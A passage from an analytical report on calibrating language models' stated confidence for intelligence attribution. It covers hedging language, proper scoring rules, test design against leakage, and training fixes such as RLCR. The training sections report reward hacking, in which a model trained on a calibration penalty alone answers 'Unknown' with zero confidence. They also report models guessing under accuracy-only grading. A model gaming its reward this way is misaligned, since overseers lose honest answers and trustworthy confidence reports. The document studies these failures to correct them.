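Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one task to another, but much of this agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Qwen3-32B's rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 across tasks, which fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. A reader can learn something from whether a model hedged, but much less from its choice of hedge, which a seven-term scale depends on.

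Hedges can also be compared with how often the answers are right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, found the value for each phrase that best predicted whether GPT-4o had answered science questions correctly. The value for "almost certain" was 0.68, compared with 0.92 for human readers, and the value for "very likely" was 0.36, compared with 0.85. These figures probably rest on few examples, since "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all received exactly the same value, and "likely" received zero. A value of zero would mean that GPT-4o was always wrong when it used the word.

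Reasoning models are harder to judge because they write long notes full of hesitation before they answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of such notes with several measures of internal confidence, mostly in small open-weight models. Across whole sets of notes, decisive wording correlated at 0.63 with confidence based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence based on repeated sampling. Whether the hedges seem to match the model's confidence therefore depends heavily on how one measures that confidence.

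Training on worked examples of reasoning made Llama 3.1 8B sound much less sure in its reasoning notes on graduate-level questions. The decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its token-based confidence rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. Prompts that asked models to express their confidence faithfully barely improved the match between wording and confidence, so training on wording is the more promising remedy. The study did not cover final answers, so it matters most to a reviewer who reads the notes as an audit trail. A "wait, maybe not" in them may reflect a habit of style rather than doubt.

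### Two scales in one sentence

A reader can also mistake a statement of likelihood for one of analytic confidence. American agencies have struggled with this distinction for decades. The National Intelligence University traces much of the trouble to the 2007 version of ICD 203, which required analysts to give confidence levels but did not define them. When setting those levels, all the agencies gave the most weight to source quality, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

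Intelligence agencies were confusing likelihood with confidence before the directive. In 1984, a committee dealing with an estimate of Soviet chemical weapons produced a "Confidence Level Table" that matched likelihood terms to probability ranges. The Defense Intelligence Agency had tried separating the two in 1976, with a percentage for likelihood and a letter for confidence in the sources, but later dropped the system. *Part 1* (2008), a post on the blog Sources and Methods, criticizes the US military's 2007 guide to joint intelligence for mixing the two again.

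Language models make the mistake easier because computer scientists use "confidence" for likelihood. If the ministry's analyst asks a model how confident it is that group A was responsible, and it answers 70%, the analyst might write:

> We have moderate confidence that group A probably broke into the ministry.

One reader will take "moderate" as a comment on the sources. Another will think that it weakens "probably" and lower the probability to about 50%. The repair is to use two sentences and give the reason for the rating:

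> Group A probably broke into the ministry (about 70%). We have moderate confidence in this judgment because the tool on the server is typical of A, but only one source says that A still controls the address.

The reader now knows that a second source on the address could change the judgment. The model's 70% is a basis for only the first sentence. None of these experiments tested whether models can rate the strength of their sources, so someone has to write the second sentence from the case file or check it against the file.

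### Words or numbers?

The evidence favours numbers for communicating probabilities. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found that readers agreed better with an official scale, and distinguished better between low and high probabilities, when they saw numbers or words with numbers than when they saw words alone. Adding words to the numbers brought no further advantage, according to their preprint. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to keep its words for likelihood but always print a numerical range beside them.

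The main objection is still the one Kent's poets raised, that a figure such as 73% suggests more precision than the evidence can support. But the extra digit does little harm to accuracy. If the true probability is 70%, writing 73% adds 0.03², or 0.0009, to the expected Brier score. If the true probability is 65% and a reader understands 20%, as the 1951 wording allowed, the error adds 0.45², or about 0.20.

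The more serious worry is that a precise figure makes thin evidence look solid. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) tested the related question of whether numbers make forecasters more credible. When forecasters gave an event a low probability, numbers made them more credible than words if the event happened, and less credible if it didn't. The format made no difference for high probabilities. Numbers therefore don't reliably increase credibility, although the experiments did not measure how good people thought the underlying evidence was. A range with a separate statement of analytic confidence addresses the worry about thin evidence better than a vague word does.

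One advantage of words over numbers is that they convey an implied recommendation more clearly. "There is some chance that the neighbour did it" and "it is doubtful that the neighbour did it" can both describe a 30% probability, but the first encourages further investigation and the second discourages it. That may suit a doctor advising a patient, but intelligence analysts are supposed to inform decisions without steering them.

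The safest way to express likelihood in a model's drafts is to have the model state a number, use ordinary software to look up the matching ICD 203 term, and print both. This prevents the model from making errors when translating between numbers and words, but it can't correct the number itself. In the exam-answer test, DeepSeek V4's average confidence was 88% and its answers were usually wrong, so printing "very likely (88%)" would have passed its overconfidence on to readers.

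## How can hedged judgments be tested when the truth is late or disputed?

An agency can test hedged judgments by scoring many of them together, but too few real attribution cases have trustworthy answers. Invented cases with a known culprit are the best substitute. Most of the evidence on how to run such tests comes from forecasting, risk estimation and the grading of written reports, and very little from attribution itself.

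Hedged judgments can be scored in large groups, although some intelligence scholars doubt that they can be scored at all. Sherman Kent thought scoring them "almost impossible". Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, list the usual reasons, for example that a judgment of 70% is never simply right or wrong and that every intelligence question is unique. Both points are true of a single judgment, but if an analyst makes a hundred judgments at 70% and only half come true, the analyst was overconfident, even if each judgment concerned a different country.

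### A score that rewards honesty

A score should give analysts no reason to state a probability they don't believe, and the Brier score meets this condition. Suppose an analyst believes with probability q that group A broke into the foreign ministry, and states the probability p. The score will be (p − 1)² if A did it and p² if not, so the analyst expects

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p²
= p² − 2pq + q
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

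The second term of the last line doesn't depend on what the analyst states. The first is never negative, and it is zero only when p = q. Since lower scores are better, the analyst gets the best expected score by stating their actual belief. An analyst who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.25 if they state 90%.

Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If the tester used the plain gap between probability and outcome instead of its square, the same analyst would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so analysts would learn to overclaim.

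The proof concerns the answer in the tester's key, which may be wrong when the truth is disputed. Suppose there are two suspects and the key names the wrong one in a tenth of cases, at random. An analyst whose 90% judgments are right 90% of the time will agree with the key only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and will look overconfident by eight percentage points. A model that had learned the key's mistakes from the same published reports could agree with it every time and score very well, so a faulty key favours copying over independent judgment.

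### When declining is the best answer

Language models sometimes guess because graders reward it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests penalise a model for admitting uncertainty, and they want the makers of existing benchmarks to change the scoring. Suppose two models each know the culprit in 60 of 100 cases, and each of the other 40 cases has four equally likely suspects. One model guesses in those 40 and gets ten right, while the other declines to answer.

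| | Right | Wrong | Declined | One point per right answer | With three points off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when unsure | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

An agency can choose the penalty to fit the certainty it requires. Say it wants a name only when the probability is above some threshold t. It gives one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and takes off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability p then expects to gain

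p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is above zero exactly when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3. For a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so even the weakest guess pays. That is how accuracy-only tests work.

In the example of the ministry's leaked tool, the tool raised the probability of A to 79% while it was mostly A's. Under the rule, naming A would then earn 0.79 − 0.21 × 3 = 0.16 points on average. After the leak, the probability was 57%, and naming A would lose 0.72 points on average. A model that weighed the evidence correctly would name A before the leak and abstain after it.

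The threshold is a policy choice. Technicians deciding which server to examine next might accept 50%, while a government about to accuse another in public might demand 95%, which requires a penalty of 19 points for a wrong answer. The tester has to tell the model the penalty before it answers. The rule gives the same point for a right answer whether the model was 76% or 99% sure, so the tester still needs to ask for a probability and score it separately.

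### Four sources of truth

Both scores need an answer to compare with the judgment. Testers can get one from four places, and each has a serious weakness.

| Source | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved forecasting questions | Clear answers to many questions | Usually nobody is trying to hide the answer |
| Old cases settled by an indictment or confession | Real attribution | Few, selective, and familiar to the models |
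| Invented cases with a known author | Certain answers, unlimited supply | May be simpler than real cases |
| Expert consensus | Available for any case | Experts can share a mistake |

Expert consensus is the weakest of the four. The CIA came to favour a laboratory origin for COVID-19 in January 2025, reportedly without new intelligence, so a test that treated the agency's view as the truth would have changed its correct answer while the evidence stayed the same. Experts can also be fooled. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which professional threat hunters were as likely to accept machine-written fake threat reports as real ones. The experiment included only ten threat hunters, so the result needs repeating.

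A tester can learn something about a hedged judgment even without knowing the correct answer. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had panels of language models estimate risks that nobody can observe directly, such as an attacker's chance of success against a given target. The models worked in rounds, reading an anonymous summary of one another's reasons before revising their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz require any reliable estimator to be accurate and calibrated on similar questions with known answers, and to move its estimates in the right direction when someone adds or removes evidence. They count agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence.

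Their known answers were the success rates of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated these rates with an average error of only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Without the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates were little better than noise, and most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names. The models evidently used prior information about particular agents, which is sensible in that task. In attribution, an estimate that depends mainly on a suspect's name might instead reflect prejudice.

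The second condition transfers more easily. If a tester deletes the tool from the ministry's file, a model that put A at 79% should return to the prior of about 50%. A model that stays at 79% wasn't using the tool as evidence. An agency could run this check on its open cases because it doesn't require knowing the culprit.

### What the model has already read

A model tested today on who carried out the cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics was probably trained on coverage of the American indictment. It could name Unit 74455 with 99% confidence from recall alone, without analyzing the evidence, and the tester would wrongly count the answer as a well-calibrated attribution.

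Forecasting researchers face the same problem in backtests, in which a model answers questions about past events as if it did not know the outcomes. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), telling the model to ignore later events fails because models cannot reliably identify which parts of their knowledge are too recent. The paper proposes a system that splits a model's reasoning into single claims, dates each one, and bases the forecast only on claims it has verified. This should catch leaks that appear in the reasoning, but a model that has learned who the culprit was could still select older clues that point to them. Other work, such as *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), tries to measure how much leaks distort backtest results.

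Another option is to disguise the case. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on security investigations, including malware and log analysis, and altered the data to remove details that might let the models recall the cases. It is hard to know when a disguise is good enough. For example, malware that takes down a ticketing website during the opening of a winter sports event is recognisable even with all names removed.

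Rani and Shukla used only reports published after a model's training ended. This prevents memorisation, but the newest cases are also the least settled. Using recent reports doesn't help if the model can search the web. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example of a search limited to older pages that returned an article on how the US Electoral College works. The article was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021, so its appearance in the results was a hint about what happened.

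### The cases that somebody solved

The choice of cases can also reveal the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists then write less about it, so a test later built from news reports will include fewer questions about the company than a forecaster would have faced at the time. In attribution, if every case in a test ended in an American indictment, a model could do well by naming the governments whose officers American prosecutors tend to charge.

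Solved cases also over-represent careless attackers. Suppose groups A and B each commit 50 break-ins, and investigators eventually solve 20 of A's but only two of B's. A is the culprit in 91% of the solved cases. A model that assigns A a 91% probability every time would look perfectly calibrated on those cases, even though A committed only half of all the break-ins.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* proposes using only questions for which the tester could by now confirm every possible answer. An election meets this condition because officials announce the winner, whoever it is. A break-in meets it only if the truth would have become known no matter who was responsible, and a competent intelligence service tries to keep its role secret.

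An agency can avoid leakage by recording each attribution and its probability at the time, then waiting. It should keep the unsettled cases in the record. Suppose it makes 100 attributions and later learns that 24 were right and 6 were wrong. The hit rate for those 30 is 80%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 24% to 94%, depending on the other 70. By then the agency will probably have replaced the model, so the record will be better evidence about the agency's working methods than about its current model.

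### What the forecasting tournaments show

Live forecasting tournaments avoid leakage because participants answer before anyone knows the outcome. The forecasting website Metaculus runs one called FutureEval, in which AI programs, or bots, compete with professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against a team of ten professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

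| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The best humans may still be ahead, since four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The result also holds only for the best bots, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A head-to-head score measures who forecast better, not whether events the bots called 80% likely happened 80% of the time.

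In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from another tournament. (Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record.) Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed such claims in *Not So Fast*. It pointed to the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, but the 2026 results have since made that argument outdated. Its other objections hold up better. Tournament questions are short-term, and an AI that follows market prices will copy the market's overreactions.

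Some of this skill should carry over to attribution, because forecasters also have to start from a base rate and adjust it by the right amount. But forecasters can often consult polls, prices or other people's predictions, while no market gives odds on whether a particular group broke into a ministry. Forecasters also learn the outcome within months, so developers can correct their bots, whereas attribution provides hardly any feedback. The biggest difference is that attackers may try to deceive analysts. The Olympic attackers spent months preparing to imitate another group, while nobody plants evidence to mislead a forecaster about next quarter's car sales. The FutureEval results are therefore good evidence that models can handle probabilities, but they tell us almost nothing about how models handle false flags.

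### How many judgments does a test need?

Chance alone can make a calibrated analyst look miscalibrated. The standard error of a hit rate, roughly the size of a typical chance deviation, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the stated probability and n is the number of judgments. For 20 judgments at 80%, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/20), or about 9 percentage points. A calibrated analyst will often be right 14 or 18 times instead of 16, and even 13 would be only weak evidence of miscalibration.

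Halving the error takes four times as many cases, so reducing it to 2 percentage points takes 400. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an analyst's "80%" judgments come true 70% of the time, a tester needs about 140 such judgments. That is for a single level of probability, and the ICD 203 scale has seven bands.

ECE overstates miscalibration in small samples, because luck in either direction raises it. A perfectly calibrated analyst who makes 20 judgments at 80% confidence will have an ECE of about 7 percentage points on average.

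Similar cases add less information than unrelated ones. Suppose 100 intrusions come from ten campaigns of ten intrusions each, and an analyst who is right about one intrusion in a campaign tends to be right about the others (a correlation of 0.5). The 100 judgments then carry about as much information as 18 independent ones.

Testers can use invented cases when the truth is late or disputed. If a tester builds a case from known priors and known rates, Bayes' rule gives the correct probability q for each suspect. When a model states a probability p, the tester can calculate (p − q)², the avoidable part of the model's expected Brier score, without waiting for an outcome. A model that states 90% when the evidence supports 70% has made a measurable error in that one case, whoever is guilty. Michael and colleagues used life tables in this way for LifeEval.

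### Grading the report instead of the answer

Agencies can also grade the reasoning in a report long before the truth is known. ODNI's reviewers use a rubric based on ICD 203 that rates a report on each standard, usually as poor, fair, good or excellent. Marcoci and colleagues point out that such grading improves analysis only if different raters reach similar scores, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgments.

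Two experiments tested the first two assumptions by having postgraduate students grade reports on invented intelligence problems. In the first, 41 students received no training. Their agreement with one another was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and their scores correlated at only 0.29 with those of experienced evaluators. In the second, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in small groups grading a practice report. Both figures were higher, at 0.61.

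The apparent gain from training is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for agreement overlap widely, running from −0.33 to 0.65 without training and from −0.10 to 0.89 with it. Students who had practised together also graded the same report, so they may have agreed because their group had developed its own reading of the rubric.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 people with experience of marking essays graded 64 reports after two hours of training. The reliability of a single rater was poor (0.37). Averaging three raters' scores raised it to 0.61, and averaging all 15 raised it to 0.90. Some of the disagreement came from the standard on charts and other visual material. When that standard was left out, three raters were about as reliable as six using the full rubric. These reports also dealt with invented problems.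 *Better Together* recommends at least three raters for real reports, which are harder to grade.

Another problem with adding up the ratings is that a badly flawed report can still score well. In these experiments, a report with hopeless logic and top marks on the other seven standards would score 21 out of 24. Marcoci and colleagues also tried a system that requires a minimum rating on every standard for each grade. This stops high marks on some standards from making up for a failure on another, but after the practice session, sets of three raters agreed less under this system (0.49) than when they added up the points.

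The way the rubric scores accuracy is a particular weakness for detecting overclaiming. Raters who don't know the outcome cannot tell whether a judgment is accurate, so they instead rate it as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned. In both studies, unconditioned judgments earned the most points, so a draft could gain a point by dropping a justified condition.

A tired rater may also reward a paragraph headed "Alternatives" without checking whether the alternatives are serious. Language models write such paragraphs easily, so a high score may mean even less for a model's draft than for an analyst's.

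Nobody has shown publicly that reports with high scores are more often right. Marcoci and colleagues did not test that assumption, and they could not obtain the few studies that reportedly found a link. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that agencies relied on respected insiders' common sense instead of systematic testing when they set their standards.

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is a short research question from a US Air Force unit, with no method or results. It asks how to verify that a model is objective, independent of politics, and faithful to its sources. These qualities need different tests. Software can check whether a cited report exists, and a person can check whether it supports the claim. One report isn't enough to judge objectivity, but comparing reports with the country names swapped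 can reveal some failures.

Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of AI in open-source intelligence and cyber investigations and found none that showed a system producing fully verified intelligence. They count intelligence as fully verified when a reader can trace every claim to a source, the stated confidence is calibrated, the report discloses disagreements between sources, and an analyst has reviewed it. This is their own standard, though it overlaps with ICD 203. The finding mainly shows how little researchers have tested, so it doesn't prove that the newest models would fail.

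One study in the survey tested models on attribution, using a workflow taken from Microsoft's security analysts. No model wrote an acceptable report on complex questions about who was responsible. The models had trouble communicating confidence and telling apart groups with overlapping tactics, techniques and procedures. In another study, GPT-4o scored 91% on a multiple-choice test of security knowledge, while human experts averaged 72%. A high score on such a test is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will write attribution reports.

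### A proposed test for attribution

The following test is only a proposal. A tester writes 200 case files about break-ins at fictional ministries by fictional groups. For each file, a computer picks the culprit according to set priors, then picks the traces according to set rates for each group. The file describes the groups' records and habits and states how often attackers forge evidence, because without that figure there is no single correct probability.

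| Part of the test | What the tester varies | What a good answer looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Graded evidence | Clues added or removed, so that the correct probability of the leading suspect ranges from 35 to 95% | The stated probability rises and falls with the correct one |
| False flags | A planted clue in a fifth of the files, half of them with a detectable inconsistency | Suspicion where the forgery shows, and caution where it doesn't |
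| Name swaps | Two real countries that exchange places in the same file | The log-odds move only by the difference in priors |
| Insufficient evidence | Files in which no suspect reaches 75% | The model abstains |
| Source quality | Pairs of files with the same correct probability, one with well-checked sources and one with a single doubtful source | The same likelihood but lower analytic confidence |

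The model gives a probability for each suspect and for "someone else", adding up to 100%. It is told that a wrong name loses three points, and then names a culprit or answers "insufficient evidence". Finally, it rates its analytic confidence and gives a reason. The tester scores the probabilities by their squared distance from the correct ones, and reports the false-flag files separately because a combined score could look good even if the model failed on them. For the name swaps, the tester also asks for the model's priors.

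Working analysts should answer the same files as the models. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a hit rate means little unless one knows how hard the questions were, so forecasters need to be compared with one another and with groups whose abilities people understand. Thirty analysts with 20 files each would provide 600 judgments, enough to compare models with analysts as a group but not to rank individual analysts. Models and analysts should also be compared with two simple calculations, one using only the priors, which any useful judge should beat, and one applying Bayes' rule, which nobody can beat on average.

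A model might pass the test just by being good at arithmetic. Half the files should therefore describe each group's habits in words, not percentages, because Gogleva and colleagues found that models struggled most when they had to work out what each explanation predicted. The correct probability is less exact in these files, so the tester should accept a range. Writing new files for every round would keep the answers out of the models' training data.

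Generated files will still be tidier than a real network, so a smaller second set could come from security staff who break into a test network and sometimes imitate one another. The tester would know who carried out each intrusion but not the correct probability, so the scores would again depend on outcomes. With 40 such intrusions, the standard error at 80% is 6 percentage points, so the test would expose only severe overconfidence.

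## How can a model be trained to hedge as much as the evidence warrants?

A model can learn to hedge well if its training rewards accurate probabilities as well as right answers. This can remove nearly all of a model's overconfidence on questions like those in its training, with little loss of accuracy, but the benefit shrinks on unfamiliar questions. The experiments behind these findings used trivia, mathematics, science exams and similar material with known answers, and did not test attribution.

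### How post-training makes models overconfident

Before post-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, which is a proper scoring rule. If 70% of the articles about a break-in blame group A and 30% blame group B, the model gets the best average score by giving A a probability of 70%. This calibrates the model to what people wrote, which may differ from what happened.

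Calibration of this kind doesn't prevent false statements. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. The same may happen with facts about an obscure threat actor that appear in only one report.

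Post-training then changes what the model is rewarded for. In one common method, human raters compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to answers and had reward models rate them. When two copies of an answer differed only in the confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the more confident copy higher, even if human raters had rejected the answer. The experiment did not test the raters. The answers that raters compare seldom include numerical confidence scores, so the reward models may have learned that raters prefer an assured tone and applied this pattern to numbers.

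Reasoning models usually go through a further training stage, in which a program checks each answer against a key and rewards the right ones. Suppose the evidence at the foreign ministry supports group A at 79%, B at 16% and others at 5%. A model that named the suspects in those proportions would be right 65% of the time (0.79² + 0.16² + 0.05²), while one that always named A would be right 79% of the time. Training therefore pushes the probability of answering "A" towards 100%. The reward doesn't restrain the model's stated confidence either, because a right answer earns the same reward whether that confidence was 60% or 99%.

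Tests that give no credit for declining to answer also encourage guessing, as Kalai and colleagues argue. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined and made far fewer errors.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that post-training worsens calibration. It compares six open-weight models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.19, and to 0.22 when the models also used their usual chat format. Accuracy improved by a few points. The comparison treats post-training as a whole, so it can't show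 which step was responsible.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, blame poor calibration on reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. They argue that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples, should preserve calibration because it uses the same scoring rule as the first stage of training. To test this, they took Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained copies in different ways on the same questions. Supervised fine-tuning cut its ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. More reinforcement learning also lowered it slightly, to 0.135, which they attribute to better accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning damaged it.

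The repair also made the model's confidence more useful. Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the repair, its confidence was usually close to 0% or 100%, so raising the threshold from 10% to 90% only increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to 31%. After the repair, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. An agency could use such a threshold to decide which attributions need more collection or a second analyst.

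The examples have to suit the model, however. Fine-tuning on the solutions supplied with a set of school maths problems lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. When it learned from its own correct solutions instead, its accuracy rose to 94.6%. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its analysts' old reports should check for a similar loss. (GPT-4o also seemed to get worse when Mezzi and colleagues fine-tuned it on threat reports, although some of their figures look mistaken.)

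### Whose answer is it?

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with a possible answer, presented either as the model's earlier reply or as a message from the user, and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the model's own reply, depending on how they asked. The effect varied widely. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the difference was 35 points for Qwen3-30B and less than two for Llama 3.1 70B.

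This suggests a remedy that needs no training. An analyst can paste the model's attribution into a new conversation as a colleague's draft, then ask how likely it is to be right. In the experiment, calibration improved in nearly every case when answers were presented as the user's own. But this framing lowers confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, so it would worsen the calibration of a model that is already too cautious, as Claude Fable 5 was in the exam-answer test.

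### Rewarding honest confidence

A more thorough remedy changes the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

reward = o − (q − o)²

where o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the usual reward for correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the model can expect

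p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q²
= p² − (p − q)²

The average score is highest when q = p, where it equals p². Since p² grows with p, the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In the ministry's case, naming A with 79% confidence scores 0.62 on average, and naming A with 95% confidence scores 0.60. Naming B with a calibrated 16% confidence scores 0.03.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs placed among several irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, from trivia to graduate-level science.

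| Method | Correct, similar questions | ECE | Correct, other questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40% | 0.53 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 54% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model that estimates confidence | 63% | 0.07 | 54% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 56% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness had a Brier score of 0.37 on the similar questions. This equals its error rate, and is the score it would get if it gave 100% confidence every time. Telling it to reason about its uncertainty before giving a number only reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. When the researchers made the RLCR model skip that reasoning, its ECE was still only 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

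An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is much better than 0.46 but still large. On the ICD 203 scale, an error of 21 points can turn a judgment in the middle of "likely" into "very likely". On some of these questions, the model's confidence in competing answers also added up to more than 100%, the same mistake the British analysts made with the four tribes. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by also using the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning.

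### Rewards that encourage wrong answers

The balance between rewarding correctness and penalizing miscalibration matters. With only the penalty, an honest model whose answer has probability p of being correct expects a reward of −p(1 − p). This reaches its maximum of zero when p is either 1 or 0, so the model can get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and reporting no confidence in it.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. When they trained the small model Qwen 2.5 3B with the calibration penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on every set of questions. Sometimes it answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

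A subtler version appears when the calibration penalty counts double. An honest answer then earns an average of

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. The model does better to give up on those questions. On questions with missing paragraphs, Tan and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones, compared with a reward for correctness alone. The result depended on the material, since the same reward did no visible harm on one set of maths problems and reduced accuracy to almost nothing on another.

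In many attribution cases, no suspect reaches 50% probability. An analyst would want to know that A is the leading suspect at 40%, but training with the double penalty would discourage a model from reporting this.

With its single penalty, RLCR avoids the problem and is closely related to the abstention rule described by Kalai and colleagues. Suppose a tester picks the threshold t at random and counts the model's answer only if its stated confidence c is above t. A right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). If low thresholds are more common than high ones, with a density of 2(1 − t), the average scores are

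right: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²
wrong: −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

RLCR uses exactly these rewards, so it trains a model for many thresholds at once, including the 50% that might satisfy a technician. But thresholds above 95% receive only 0.25% of the total weight. A government that wants that much certainty before it accuses another state should choose a reward that gives high thresholds more weight. The proof by Tan and colleagues allows this.

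### Training the wording

An intelligence report contains many judgments, often without numbers, so a reward that scores one answer and one percentage cannot score the whole report. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

One method trains a model in two stages. In the first stage, the model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarises them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs make a claim, the summary states it with about 90% confidence. The original model then learns to write such summaries directly. In the second stage, it writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that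 the reader assigns to the right answer.

A phrase as vague as "serious possibility" would score poorly under this reward. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B this way and compared it with a version trained only to be factually correct. Human readers' forecasts were significantly better calibrated when they used the new version, and about as accurate. The benefit carried over to biomedical questions and to short biographies, a task not included in the training, although simulated readers did the judging there. The model was also about as well calibrated as far more knowledgeable versions of GPT-4, so a model can be well calibrated without being very knowledgeable.

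The readers had instructions to ignore what they already knew. A minister who remembers the neighbour's past break-ins won't do that, so an agency would have to include readers with opinions of their own. Tan and colleagues describe a later method that attaches a confidence score to each sentence and rewards the score according to whether the sentence is true. This would make overstated sentences easier to find, but someone has to know which sentences are true, and in attribution that is often what analysts are trying to establish.

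### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Developers can also leave the model alone and adjust its probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every answer by a fixed number T:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T

With T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, while 50% stays the same. This is the reverse of squaring the odds to correct underconfident analysts. Platt scaling also allows a constant shift:

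new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Developers choose the values of T, or of a and b, that score best on cases with known answers. These methods estimate only one or two numbers, so they need far less data than retraining a model, which is an advantage in attribution.

Band and colleagues note that temperature scaling can restore calibration on multiple-choice questions after post-training has damaged it, but it can't adjust a long text that expresses confidence in words. It also can't help a model distinguish right answers from wrong ones, because it doesn't change how the model ranks its answers by confidence. If a model is equally sure of its right and wrong answers, the best possible correction lowers its confidence in both to the same level.

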